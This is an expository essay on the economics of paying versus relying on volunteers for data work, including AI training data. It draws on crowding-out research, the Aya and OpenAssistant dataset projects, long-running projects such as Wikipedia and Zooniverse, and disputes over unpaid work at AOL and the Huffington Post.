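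People may also take an offer of payment as a sign that something is wrong with the task. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) describes an experiment with 513 adults who were hesitant about vaccination. One in seven were willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined when the researchers asked them to consider being paid. Thinking about payment also lowered participants' belief that the vaccine was safe by nine percentage points. The experiment measured willingness, not actual vaccinations. Still, a volunteer who is suddenly offered money to label forum posts might reasonably wonder whether something is wrong with the posts.

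### A model of pay and reputation

Bénabou and Tirole's model adds the opinion of other people. In simple form, a person takes part if:

enjoyment + pay + reputation > cost

Enjoyment includes the satisfaction of helping, and cost includes time and effort. Pay affects reputation because others can see that someone took part but have to guess why. The table shows a volunteer whose enjoyment is worth 4 points and whose cost is 6 points.

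| Pay | Enjoyment | Reputation | Total benefit | Cost | Takes part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 6 | Yes |

With the small payment, she gains 1 point but loses 2.5 points of reputation, so she stops. The larger payment more than makes up for the loss. If any payment cuts her reputation to 0.5, the organiser has to pay more than 1.5 to get back the work she used to do for free.

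Her reputation falls because payment attracts people who want money, and observers can't tell them apart from people who care about the cause. In the simplest version of the model, generosity and interest in money are unrelated and vary equally from person to person. The weight that observers then give to generosity, when they explain why someone contributed more than others, is:

1 ÷ (1 + pay²)

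The weight on reputation is 1 without pay, a half when pay is 1, a fifth when it is 2 and a seventeenth when it is 4. Most of the reputation is lost at low levels of pay, while each extra unit of pay is worth as much to the volunteer as the last. Participation can therefore fall when pay is introduced and recover as pay rises further. People may also worry about looking greedy. If observers know little about how much someone wants money, even a tiny payment can put that person off.

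The model also applies when no one is watching. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge themselves by their actions too. Someone who edits Wikipedia under a pseudonym has no public reputation to lose, but payment could still make her see herself as less generous. Public praise can have a similar effect, because observers may suspect that a volunteer contributed for the praise.

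### Experiments with money

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied schoolchildren collecting for a charity. Bénabou and Tirole report that the children collected less when offered a reward based on how much they brought in, and cite the study as one of several in which small rewards did most of the harm, which fits the dip in the model. Fines can also backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini found that more parents picked up their children late after day-care centres began fining them for it.

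Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme, in an experiment they published in 2008. Bénabou and Tirole report these results from a 2005 version:

| Offer | Women who agreed | Men who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% | 28% |
| About $7 | 30% | 37% |
| About $7, with the option of giving it to a charity | 53% | 33% |

Women's participation fell from 52% to 30% when they were offered payment, and rose again when they could give the money away. The changes among men were small enough to be due to chance. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that appearing caring matters more to women, so they have more reputation to lose. That explanation fits, but they applied it after the results were known. The groups were also small. If they were equal in size, each had about 40 people, and the fall among women represents about nine people.

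Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier (2009) tested the role of reputation more directly. People did a simple task to earn money for charity, some in private and some knowing that others would learn how much they had done. Also paying the participants themselves increased effort in private but had little effect in public. This fits the model, since people who work in private have less reputation to lose.

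Evidence from outside the laboratory supports Titmuss less. In field studies, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that rewards raise blood donation. An experiment that asks people whether they would join a programme may not predict well what real donors do. The kind of reward may also matter. Bénabou and Tirole mention the T-shirts and lapel pins that charities give to supporters, which advertise the supporters' generosity, whereas cash casts doubt on it.

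*Short-Term Rewards Don't Sap Long-Term Motivation*, an article from Chicago Booth Review, discusses a 1999 review by Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan. They gathered published and unpublished experiments in which people earned money for a task and then could choose whether to continue unpaid. The review became a standard source for the view that money reduces interest. The article disputes that the damage lasts. One reason for caution is that someone who has just worked hard for a reward may want a rest, and a test a few minutes later can't distinguish tiredness from lost interest. These experiments also measure what happens after payment ends, so they reveal little about an annotator who is paid for as long as she works.

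### Donations to programmers on GitHub

GitHub Sponsors, launched in May 2019, lets developers set up a page where people who like their free software can send them money. In a survey of 467 developers with such a page, *Who, What, Why and How?* found that 65% had joined so that users could thank them and 13% had joined to support themselves.

In *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023) collected data on about 100,000 GitHub users. After the launch of GitHub Sponsors, which lets people donate to developers, those who signed up to receive donations created 54% more new projects a month, relative to similar developers who did not. But after receiving their first donation, developers created 16% fewer new projects and filed fewer bug reports, which help other people. The number of changes they made to their own code stayed about the same.

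Conti and colleagues think the money crowded out developers' wish to build new tools for the community. They also considered whether developers were instead disappointed by how small the donations were. GitHub initially matched up to $5,000 of the donations to a developer in the first year, so income from donations roughly halved when the matching ended, but the developers' activity did not change detectably.

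However, developers signed up for the scheme themselves rather than being assigned at random. Those who were planning to do more open-source work had more reason to join, so the 54% probably overstates the scheme's effect. The 16% fall may also reflect commitments to sponsors rather than a loss of motivation. Developers often promise sponsors something in return, such as faster bug fixes or an hour of advice. Someone who has promised bug fixes will spend more time on old projects and start fewer new ones, while writing as much code as before.

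*Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software* gives this explanation some support. Donations increased maintenance, the less enjoyable work of keeping software in order, and had little overall effect on the creation of new software. But the developers most involved in the community created less. Sponsored developers also posted fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow, though they edited and reviewed other people's posts as much as before.

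*Who, What, Why and How?* found even weaker effects. Developers changed their code slightly more often in the two weeks after a first donation than in the two weeks before. Over the next six months, their activity went from slow growth to slow decline. Half of the surveyed developers said that sponsorship motivated them a great deal or fully, but only 21% were satisfied with the amount.

Donations therefore seem to change what developers work on more than how much they work. That may benefit people who depend on the software, since volunteers often prefer starting something new to repairing something old. A translation project might benefit similarly from paying people to check sentences, since fewer volunteers enjoy checking them than writing them.

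### Paying some contributors and not others

Payment can also affect people who are not eligible for it. In November 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and the security company HackerOne began rewarding outsiders who found unknown security flaws in the programming language Python. Python's maintainers did not claim the rewards because they had a conflict of interest. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) compares Python's maintainers with those of Java, another programming language, from 2012 to 2019.

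After the rewards began, bug reports from Python's maintainers fell relative to those from Java's maintainers. Python's maintainers also proposed fewer improvements, although the scheme didn't pay anyone for those. Outsiders didn't propose enough to make up for the drop, so the total number of proposals fell.

Zhou, Hui and Kwon found a better explanation for this than resentment. Bugs became harder to find once more people were looking for them, and maintainers who spent less time on bugs learned less about what else needed improving. The Gondi project's careful translators, by contrast, withdrew because they saw others earn more for careless work. An organiser can therefore lose unpaid work even if the volunteers don't object to others being paid.

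Research on paid reviews and answers is more encouraging. Zhou, Hui and Kwon cite a 2022 study by Mishra and colleagues suggesting that people write more reviews after seeing paid ones. They also cite work, including a study of online questions and answers by Wang and colleagues, suggesting that people rewarded for one task may also do more unpaid tasks. Rewarding the best contributions seems to motivate people more than rewarding everyone who finishes, but it makes contributors compete. Competition may be harmless among restaurant reviewers, but it can do more damage in a project whose members learn from one another's work.

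### Whether annotators have voluntary motivation to lose

*When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (Santy et al., final version 2025) applies the theory of crowding out to AI training data. In the paper, good data are natural, meaning that people produced them while behaving as they normally would, for example while arguing on Reddit.

Santy and colleagues argue that workers on paid platforms such as MTurk start out with some interest in the task as well as a wish for money. The interest fades and the quality of the work drops. Data collectors respond with higher pay and tighter control, which makes the work feel even less like a choice. Workers then aim for speed, often by handing the task to a chatbot. Splitting the work into tasks that take seconds makes this worse, because someone who labels one sentence after another can't see what the work is for. Santy and colleagues want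 collectors to give up control over individual tasks and design places where people want to contribute.

The argument that payment undermines interest is weak where it assumes that workers had much interest to begin with. The children in Lepper's study liked drawing before anyone offered them a reward, whereas many annotators signed up to earn money. Suppose an annotator gets 1 point of enjoyment from a task, gains no reputation from it, and gives up 6 points' worth of time and effort. She will work only if the pay is worth more than 5 points. Even if payment destroyed all of her enjoyment, the employer could make up for it with one more point of pay.

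*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) makes much the same argument. Researchers have claimed that money undermines motivation only in work that depends on people's interest, and the paper assumes that annotators' interest is low. In its experiment, higher pay improved their performance. *Incentives to Participate in Online Research* adds that money may "crowd in" motivation by strengthening people's existing wish to earn.

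*Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016) reports another experiment, on whether mentioning money spoils a task. 1,135 MTurk workers labelled emotions after reading different explanations of how they would be rewarded. The wording did not affect how much they enjoyed the task. On difficult items, agreement was lowest among workers who had read only an appeal to their honesty. If mentioning money had weakened workers' desire to do good work, that group should have had the highest agreement.

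Some annotators are motivated by more than money. *Role of Intrinsic Motivation in User Interface Design to Enhance Worker Performance* (2020) cites research in which enjoyment, autonomy and the use of skills mattered more to MTurk workers than money did. It also cites a study in which money did motivate good work among workers in India, for whom MTurk can be the main source of income. A doctor who takes on data work partly because she likes difficult cases has much more voluntary motivation that payment could weaken than someone who needs the money for rent.

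Even where work gets worse over time, crowding out is only one possible cause. Boredom, short time limits and better chatbots would have the same effect, and a piece rate rewards haste whether or not a worker was ever interested in the task. A convincing test would measure workers' interest on their first day, pay them in different ways for the same task, and measure their interest again months later. Santy and colleagues rely instead on experiments like Lepper's and on the contrast between paid platforms and sites such as Wikipedia.

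Their concern that data could become less human is better supported for work that depends on sincerity. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people recorded video appeals for a charity. Some would receive $1 for every $10 their video raised. The researchers then gave 243 viewers an extra $3 each to keep or donate. Viewers knew nothing about the personal incentive, but they donated less after watching people who had it. A checker who compared the videos with a list of requirements might not have noticed the difference. The same could happen in a dataset of personal advice or condolence letters.

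For other writing, what people are paid for may matter more than whether they are paid. *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI* reports a randomised trial in which people did creative writing with AI. Those rewarded for originality produced a more varied set of texts than those rewarded for quality alone. They still used AI, but in different ways. A collector worried about getting thousands of similar answers could try paying for variety before giving up on payment.

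### Rewards that come as a surprise

Santy and colleagues agree that contributors should share in the value of what they produce, even when they produce it by playing a game. They worry that people who expect payment will start to work for it, so they suggest recognising contributions afterwards. Lepper's experiment is evidence for this idea, because the children who got an unexpected reward kept drawing.

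But a project can surprise people only once. If it sends its first thousand translators an unexpected $50, the next thousand will hear about it and expect the same. If no money comes, they may lose interest, even though they would have been content if nobody had mentioned money. Gallus saw the same problem with monthly awards.

A secret reward also does nothing for people who can't afford to work unpaid, because they never join. Those who do join have to decide how much time to give without knowing what they will get for it. Surprise payments make most sense when the organisers didn't expect the money either, for instance if a company buys a licence to a dataset that volunteers finished years ago.

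### When payment displaces, leaves alone or adds to voluntary effort

Payment is most likely to displace voluntary effort when people already contribute gladly, others admire them for it, and the payment per item is small. Ten cents a sentence adds little to a translator's income, but it is enough to make her wonder whether she is being generous or badly paid. If she comes to see translating as a job, ending the payments may not restore her original motivation.

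Payment is unlikely to affect voluntary effort when it goes to work that volunteers were not doing. If a project pays someone to run its server, a volunteer translator has no reason to doubt her motives. The same applies to paying annotators who would never have labelled the data for free.

Payment can add to voluntary effort when the cost keeps willing people away. Suppose a woman would get 4 points of enjoyment and 3 of reputation from a translation workshop, but has to miss a shift at work, which brings her cost to 9. If the organisers make up 3 points of lost wages, her cost falls to 6, below the 7 points she gains, and she can come. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, how much observers doubt a person's motives depends on what she gains beyond what she gives up, so even a fairly large payment need not hurt her reputation if it only replaces lost earnings. The Gondi workshop covered its translators'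 costs in this way.

Organisers can also let contributors donate their payment to charity, as in the blood-donor experiment. People who need the money can keep it, and the others can show that they didn't come for it. The choice should be private, though. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people may hesitate to refuse a reward publicly, because refusing can look like an attempt to win admiration.

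## Keeping volunteer-led data projects going

A project can bring a translator to a ten-day workshop by covering her lost wages, but building a dataset in dozens of languages may take a year. Most volunteers leave long before that, often just because they lose interest or run out of time. To keep going, a project has to replace them as fast as they leave or give more of them a reason to stay.

### How many people turn up on an ordinary day

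The number of volunteers active on a typical day is roughly the number who join each day multiplied by the number of days each one contributes. If ten people join every day and each contributes on five days, about 50 will be active each day once the numbers level off. Doubling the number of days each person contributes has the same effect as doubling recruitment. If recruitment stops, the number of active volunteers falls to zero as the remaining ones leave.

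Aya had 2,997 registered users, and its contributors were active on five days on average. That works out to roughly 41 active contributors a day over the project's full year, or 62 a day over the eight months when it collected data.

Many people who registered also seem to have written nothing that reached the finished dataset. Singh and colleagues report an average of 24.75 contributors per language, or about 1,600 people across 65 languages, and fewer if some wrote in more than one. With 1,600 people, the estimate falls to 33 people working each day over eight months. By any of these figures, the average language had less than one person working on it on a given day.

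An average of five days can hide large differences between volunteers. Suppose 90 of 100 volunteers contribute on two days each and the other ten on 32 days each. The average is five, but those ten people supply 64% of the working days. If three of those ten leave early, the project can lose as much work as 48 of the other 90 would have done.

A small share of volunteers can give much of the time a project receives. Ponciano and Brasileiro (2015), in *Finding Volunteers' Engagement Profiles in Human Computation for Citizen Science Projects*, studied two projects on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify images for scientists. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers describe the shapes of galaxies. Among the 23,547 who were active on at least two days, the 16% who stayed longest gave 46% of the time. In the Milky Way Project, where volunteers mark bubbles in images of our galaxy, the equivalent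 group was 13% of volunteers and gave 40% of the time.

These long-stayers came back now and then over many months, while another group worked on most days for a short period and then left. An organiser who looked only at last week's activity would think the long-stayers had given up. Their share is large partly because of how the researchers grouped people, since anyone who stays longer has more chances to contribute. The pattern still suggests that an occasional message to people who have been away for a month is worth sending.

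### OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers

More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks for OpenAssistant, an average of about 46 each. They wrote 152,867 messages in 35 languages and judged one another's work. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably overrepresents the interests and values of the few people who did a large share of this work.

The organisers designed the work for volunteers who might leave at any moment, splitting each conversation into separate steps such as writing a request, answering it, or ranking two answers. If a volunteer left after one answer, the project kept that answer and gave the next step to somebody else. Asking one person for a whole conversation would have left many unfinished. Even so, there were so many opening requests that only 10,968 conversations, about a sixth of the total, were complete when the organisers published the first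 dataset.

New volunteers came largely through publicity. The project grew out of an English-speaking community of machine-learning enthusiasts and gained contributors when videos about it appeared on YouTube. Spanish became its second most common language after well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community promoted it. Such publicity can bring in thousands of people in a week, but it depends on somebody continuing to make videos and attracts people who already watch them. According to the organisers' survey, 89% of contributors were male and their median age was 26.

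OpenAssistant did not pay its contributors, but it still needed expensive resources. Redmond AI gave it computing power to train its models, and Stability AI and Hugging Face gave it computing power to run them. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, provided legal help. More than 200 people contributed to OpenAssistant's public code repository.

More than 95% of the 270 people who answered the survey were glad they had contributed, but only about 62% found the tasks enjoyable and engaging, and 41% found them repetitive. Many apparently valued the project more than the tasks, which may help explain why people can be proud of a project and still stop contributing to it.

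The organisers advertised the survey on Discord, where the community chatted, so it mostly reached people who were still involved. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that active contributors were more likely to respond. Suppose 1,000 people join a project, 900 leave disappointed after a day, and the 100 who stay are all happy. If 50 happy volunteers and five disappointed ones answer a survey, 91% of the answers will be positive, although only 10% of the volunteers were satisfied. In OpenAssistant's case, 2% of the volunteers responded. The survey shows that the project had a loyal core, but not why the others left.

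In October 2023 the organisers announced that OpenAssistant was complete. They then published a final dataset, OASST2, with the messages written up to 5 November. Contributions seem to have slowed sharply before the announcement. The project's first release had 161,443 messages, gathered in about four months to mid-April, or roughly 40,000 a month. The final one had 208,584, so the next seven months added only about 47,000, or roughly 7,000 a month.

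The announcement explains why the project closed, but not why volunteers had slowed down. They may have felt the job was done, because the organisers had already released a dataset and several models. By July 2023, Meta had also released Llama 2, a chatbot model that most people could use for free, so volunteers who wanted an alternative to ChatGPT had less reason to build one themselves.

### Where Aya's volunteers were, and where they were not

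Aya began in the research community of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. In January 2023, members held an introductory call and formed three technical teams. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, describes data collection as the biggest challenge, since the organisers had to find speakers of each language and persuade them to write.

The project described in Cohere For AI's *Accelerating multilingual AI through open science* relied on volunteers called language ambassadors, who recruited speakers of their own language, explained the task and celebrated progress. Partner organisations also held events or spread the word, including student clubs in India, a linguistics group in Nigeria and a university faculty in Malaysia. Ambassadors can reach people who would never see a post by an AI company, such as grandparents, and more than one contributor sat down with theirs to write examples.

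Recruitment also depended on small technical choices. At first, people could sign in only through Discord, which is unavailable or little used in some countries, so the organisers added Google sign-in. About 46% of users visited the site on a phone. Requiring a desktop computer and a Discord account would have lost the project many potential contributors.

The finished dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages. The median language had 15 contributors, but 12 languages had five or fewer. English had 130, although the organisers had asked people to concentrate on other languages. English was a second language for 95 of those 130 contributors.

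Larger groups did not always produce more examples. Malagasy, Madagascar's main language, had the most, with 14,597, and Kurdish had the fewest, with 79. Across the project, 24 people each earned at least 5,000 points, equivalent to writing 2,500 new examples.

When one person writes all the examples in a language, a model trained on them can pick up that person's spelling, opinions and mistakes. One careful teacher could still write better data than 15 people in a hurry, but a developer who doesn't speak the language would find it hard to tell whether the project had such a contributor.

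Having few contributors also narrows what the data cover. Singh and colleagues point out that examples in French might describe the food and history of France but hardly mention Quebec, Togo or Senegal. Recruiting 50 more people in Paris would not solve this, because where contributors come from matters more here than how many there are. In Malay, nobody contributed examples in the regional dialects widely spoken in some Malaysian states.

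Languages with few volunteers can miss out on testing as well as training. The organisers considered a language for their human-written test only if it had at least 2,000 new examples, and left it out of the dataset altogether if it had fewer than 50 contributions. People had registered to write in 134 languages, including dialects, but fewer than half reached the dataset.

Contributors' circumstances affected how long they stayed. The Burmese group started with 35 motivated volunteers, but they withdrew when fighting broke out in Myanmar. The ambassador for Armenian also had to leave because of a conflict. Other people missed parts of meetings because of power cuts. A badge or a better website would not have kept the Burmese group together, and an organiser who compared only the numbers might wrongly conclude that Burmese speakers cared less than others.

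### Finishing and fading away

A project can stop because it has met its goals or because too few people are left to continue. These can look the same from outside, since the website stops being updated in both cases. They can be told apart by comparing the results with the organisers' original targets, or by asking whether the organisers would have continued if a thousand new volunteers had joined.

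By these tests, OpenAssistant had mixed results. It published the open dataset it had promised, which other researchers could use. But Kilcher and colleagues had planned more work, including collecting rankings of answers written by their own models. The number of new messages had also fallen by more than 80% before the project closed.

Aya met its main goal of producing a multilingual dataset and a model that could follow instructions in 101 languages. The organisers had also hoped for human-written examples in all 101. The project succeeded for Malagasy speakers, but some other languages never attracted enough people, so the model also had to learn from machine translations.

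Some of Aya's community kept contributing after the dataset was complete. Before Cohere released a later model, Aya Expanse, it invited 110 ambassadors to help shape how the model worked in their languages. In April 2024 a community member proposed Maya, a version of Aya that could also understand images, and two others volunteered to help lead it. Another group collected 20,911 exam questions in 18 languages to test models that read both text and pictures. These projects started with people who already knew one another, which is much easier than recruiting 3,000 strangers.

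Low volunteer retention isn't always a failure. A project that collects the 20,000 sentences it needs has succeeded, even if each volunteer stayed for only an afternoon. Retention matters more when the work takes practice, when the data have to stay up to date, or when a language has too few speakers to replace volunteers who leave.

### What an invitation changes

The wording of an invitation can affect volunteers' work. Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, tested this on Zooniverse with photographs herders had taken of grazing land in northern Kenya. Volunteers answered six questions about each picture, such as whether it showed green grass, trees or animals.

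Zooniverse emailed 3,300 of its users, whom the researchers had randomly divided into three equal groups. All three groups received the same basic invitation. One group's email added that contributions would help advance crowd science and machine learning. Another group's email added that volunteers would save the researchers time and replace paid student assistants. The project's web pages repeated these points.

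Adding a sentence to the invitation about the benefit to science or about saving labour made no significant difference to how many people took part. The basic invitation drew 61 volunteers, the one mentioning science drew 72 and the one mentioning labour drew 64. But the sentence about science probably did improve the work. Volunteers who read it answered all six questions correctly for 49% of pictures, compared with 35% for those who got the basic invitation. The figure for those who read about saving labour was 45%, though that difference from the basic invitation could easily be chance.

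The more accurate volunteers classified fewer pictures. People with the basic invitation classified more than twice as many as those who had read about saving labour. Once accuracy was taken into account, the three groups did not differ significantly in how much good work they produced. Lyons and Zhang calculate that with about 260 people in each group, the basic invitation would probably have led to the most good work.

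An organiser should choose the invitation to suit the task. If ten people will look at every picture, the majority can outvote a careless answer, so a short invitation that brings in lots of quick work may be best. If a translation project has only two speakers of a language, neither can outvote the other, so the organiser has more reason to explain what the work is for.

The extra sentence may have made people more careful or attracted different people. Among volunteers who answered a survey, those who got the basic invitation already spent more time on Zooniverse than those who had read about saving labour. This only hints that the invitations attracted different people, because fewer than half of the participants answered the survey. The experiment covered a single project and did not test whether people came back for another.

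Meeting volunteers in person may help too. *Project PIAF* (Keraron, Lancrenon and colleagues, 2020) describes how a French government office and the company reciTAL collected questions and answers about French Wikipedia articles. They held events where staff sat with volunteers and explained how AI models work, since most people had come out of curiosity about AI. Keraron and colleagues believe having staff there increased engagement, though they had no events without staff for comparison. Volunteers could also choose their general subject, such as sport or history. This kind of attention takes staff time, which a project without income can rarely afford for long.

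### Who pays for the projects that last

Wikipedia, Zooniverse, Mozilla Common Voice and Masakhane have all lasted longer than the year or so that Aya and OpenAssistant spent on their datasets. Volunteers do most of the visible work on Wikipedia, Zooniverse and Common Voice, but paid staff keep all three running. Masakhane began as a community of researchers and later received large grants.

| Project | Who pays for staff and servers | Who checks the work | Where new contributors come from |
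|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, since 2001 | Mostly small donors, through the Wikimedia Foundation | Volunteer editors and administrators | Readers who notice something to correct |
| Zooniverse, which grew out of Galaxy Zoo (2007) | Universities, a planetarium and research grants | Other volunteers who see the same image, and the research teams | Users of its other projects, and publicity for new ones |
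| Common Voice, since 2017 | Mozilla, with grants from companies, foundations and governments | Other volunteers, who listen to recordings | Speakers whom each language's community recruits |
| Masakhane, since 2019 | Grants, and members' universities and employers | Members, and paid annotators on some datasets | Students and researchers who work on African languages |

Wikipedia is the richest of the four by far. In the year to June 2024, the Wikimedia Foundation spent about $178 million, including more than $100 million on salaries and benefits but only about $3 million on internet hosting. Staff handle the software, legal work and fundraising, while volunteers write the articles and settle most disputes. The communities also choose their own administrators, who can block vandals and delete pages, so the foundation doesn't pay for most day-to-day moderation.

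Wikipedia can survive with a tiny proportion of active users because so many people visit it. Lyons and Zhang put the number of registered users at more than 37 million, of whom about 123,000 (0.3%) contributed regularly. Most of the others had probably forgotten accounts they made years earlier. At that rate, a project for a language with 50,000 speakers would have 150 regular contributors even if every speaker signed up. Relying on a small share of users also requires people to keep visiting the site, which AI answers make less likely.

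Zooniverse hosts images from researchers in many fields on one website, so volunteers who finish with galaxies can move on to penguins or old handwriting. Sharing volunteers this way helps projects replace those who leave, whereas a new project on its own website would have to find all of its volunteers itself. Of the 6,093 Milky Way Project volunteers whom Ponciano and Brasileiro studied, 2,485 (41%) were also among the Galaxy Zoo volunteers in their study.

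Zooniverse needs little from each volunteer because it has so many. Henry Sauermann and Chiara Franzoni followed seven of its projects for 180 days, during which 100,386 people gave about 129,500 hours, an average of 1.3 hours each. At the $12 an hour that universities then typically paid undergraduates, this work would have cost more than $1.5 million.

It is harder to find money for a volunteer project's website than for the work done on it. Zooniverse depends on grants and on its host institutions, including the Adler Planetarium in Chicago and the universities of Oxford and Minnesota. Grants usually pay for something new, but a website with a million users needs repairs every week. Fortson, Shanley and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research*, include Zooniverse among successful projects that lack sustainable resources,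 especially for the platform itself. They ask the United States government for permanent funding. Several of them help to run Zooniverse and would benefit from such funding, but they also know better than most people how hard it is to get.

Volunteers for Common Voice record themselves reading sentences aloud, and other volunteers listen and vote on whether the speaker read the sentence correctly. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, started the project partly to supply its own speech recognition software, DeepSpeech. Common Voice continued after Mozilla stopped developing DeepSpeech, which suggests that a dataset with many outside users can continue after its original purpose ends. In 2021 the chip company Nvidia gave the project $1.5 million, and a group that included the Gates Foundation and the German and British governments gave $3.4 million, mainly for work on Swahili.

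Communities do much of Common Voice's recruiting. Speakers who want to add their language translate the website and collect sentences for people to read. This shows that a group exists before Mozilla spends much on the language, but it leaves out languages with nobody able to organise the work. In 2025 Common Voice published collections of spontaneous speech, in which people answer questions in their own words. Answering questions gives experienced contributors something new to do and suits speakers who find it hard to read their language.

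Since October 2025, users have had to download Common Voice datasets through Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can share data on terms they choose. Mozilla can now see more easily who uses the recordings, which could help it persuade funders. It is too early to know whether the change will affect how many people contribute.

Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on African languages, relies more on members helping one another. A student who joins can find collaborators, advice and a chance to publish. Masakhane's 2020 paper on machine translation lists "∀", the mathematical symbol for "for all", as its first author to represent the whole community. Singh and colleagues cite the translation project as a model for Aya and credit it with producing data in 30 African languages.

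Masakhane still needed money despite its members' enthusiasm. Its later datasets received grants from organisations such as Lacuna Fund, which pays for data that poorer countries need, and in July 2025 Google announced a $3 million grant to the Masakhane Research Foundation. Such grants can pay annotators, but they tie part of the work to funders' priorities, and a community with few paid staff can lose a lot of time to applications and reports.

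### What the survivors have in common

All four projects have support that doesn't depend on any one volunteer. A foundation pays for Wikipedia's servers, and a planetarium employs people to maintain the Zooniverse website. Donors gave OpenAssistant generous amounts of computing power, but that couldn't be used to pay staff to answer volunteers' questions in the years ahead.

Long-running projects also keep having new work to do. The world keeps changing, so an encyclopedia is never complete, and scientists keep taking pictures. Common Voice and Masakhane can add another language or another kind of data. OpenAssistant and Aya each aimed at one large release, which gave people a reason to hurry but less reason to stay afterwards.

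Each project also attracts new people without a recruitment campaign. Readers come to Wikipedia for information, and students come to Masakhane to find colleagues. This may be the hardest feature to copy, because creating a website that millions of people want to visit is harder than applying for a grant.

These similarities may not be what kept the projects going. Some failed projects may also have had paid staff, plenty of work and a friendly community, but failed projects leave fewer records. Their websites disappear, their organisers move to other jobs, and few people write a paper about a dataset that attracted only a handful of volunteers. OpenAssistant and Aya are themselves unusually successful examples, since both produced a large dataset and a detailed account of how they made it.

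A fair comparison would list projects when they open and follow all of them, including those that close within a month. Organisers could publish how many people contributed each month and why the project ended. The next organiser can learn more from a record that 35 Burmese volunteers left because of a war than from a total of 3,000 registered users.

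## Unpaid work and private profit

OpenAssistant and Aya published their volunteers' work under open licences, so a company may train a chatbot on it and charge for the chatbot without paying the volunteers. The volunteers could find this out before they started. Other contributors were working unpaid for a friendly website when it became a valuable business. Some call this exploitation, and they have gone on strike, sued or deleted their work.

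### The argument and the usual reply

The exploitation argument has three premises: contributors create something valuable, a company keeps nearly all the money made from it, and the contributors never properly agreed to this, because they gave their work for another purpose or had no real choice. If all three are true, the company has taken unfair advantage of the contributors and owes them something.

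Miceli, Dinika and colleagues make a similar case for paid data workers in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. They describe wages as low, especially given the value the work generates, and report that employers often hire people from vulnerable backgrounds, who depend on the job. An annotator who needs the money for rent may be unable to turn down a contract that they are legally free to refuse.

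The usual defence of profiting from unpaid work is that volunteers received what they wanted. Someone who answered questions for fun still had that fun, even if the website is later sold. Contributors may also have accepted an open licence that allows commercial use. The company pays for servers and staff, and volunteers don't have to cover its losses if it fails.

The first premise is true of contributors as a group, though one person's text usually adds little. The second is harder to establish than it looks, because a high valuation isn't the same as profit. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion based on what they hope it will earn. Most disputes are therefore about the third premise, which concerns consent.

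One way to test whether a company's profit is unfair to an unpaid contributor is to ask whether she would still have contributed if she had known what the company would do. A programmer who wanted to help as many strangers as possible might say yes, in which case the profit hasn't harmed her. A student who thought he was helping a university study might say no. An open licence gives permission but doesn't settle the question, because someone who accepted it in 2012 was probably thinking of teachers and other programmers, and websites often require the licence as a condition of posting.

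An employer may have to pay people even if they are willing to work for free. CJR's *AOL Settled with Unpaid “Volunteers” for $15 Million* (2011) describes a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1985. About 300 members of a religious foundation worked without wages in its businesses and protested against being paid. The foundation still had to pay them the minimum wage, partly because free labour gave it an unfair advantage over competitors. Professional translators could likewise complain of unfair competition from a company that gets its translations from volunteers, even if the volunteers are happy to do the work.

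### AOL's volunteers

In the 1990s the American online service AOL relied on volunteers to host chat rooms, watch message boards and help new members. AOL gave them free accounts in return. *Emerging Sources of Labor on the Internet* (2003) puts AOL's rates at $3 to $6 an hour while it charged by the hour, so a volunteer who spent 60 hours a month online saved at least $180.

AOL then switched to a flat monthly fee, which made the same reward worth much less. *The Dial-Up Volunteer Army* (Smith, 2021) cites a 1999 article that put the price of an account at $21.95 a month. Volunteers had to work at least four hours a week, or about 17 a month. For the volunteer in the example, the value of the free account fell from more than $10 per hour of work to $1.27. The few who worked 60 hours a week were getting about eight cents an hour.

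AOL also tried to take back part of the reward. According to InternetNews' *AOL Volunteers Sue For Back Wages*, volunteers went on strike in 1996 after AOL announced that it would charge them $5 a month, and a man who organised the strike says AOL dismissed him for it. Meanwhile, the work had become more like a job. New volunteers trained for three months, and they had shifts, timecards and reports. By 2000, AOL had about 14,000 volunteers.

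In 1999 former volunteers sued for back pay. An executive at another online community asked Salon (1999) whether looking after a community was labour or "something that they enjoy". It can be both, and whether someone counts as an employee under American labour law doesn't depend on what either side calls the work. As CJR explains, courts consider how permanent the relationship is, how closely the company controls the work and who profits from it. By those standards, the timecards and compulsory hours helped the volunteers' case.

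No court decided whether AOL's volunteers were employees. AOL failed to have their lawsuit dismissed, closed the volunteer programme in 2005 and later settled, reportedly for $15 million, more than ten years after they sued. About 2,000 volunteers had joined the lawsuit, so the average payment would be $7,500 before any legal fees.

### The Huffington Post's bloggers

The Huffington Post, a news and opinion website founded in 2005, published unpaid bloggers alongside its paid staff. It offered the bloggers exposure and never promised them money. AOL bought the site in 2011 for $315 million, and the bloggers received none of it.

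Jonathan Tasini, who had written 216 unpaid articles for the site according to Courthouse News, sued with several other bloggers. They valued the unpaid contributions at $105 million, a third of the sale price, which would have been $7,000 each if shared equally among the site's roughly 15,000 bloggers. Their brief, *Tasini v. Huffington Opposition to MTD* (2012), relied on unjust enrichment, the principle that a court can make someone give up a benefit it would be unfair to keep. They argued that the site had asked for their articles and publicity, and that these had made it valuable.

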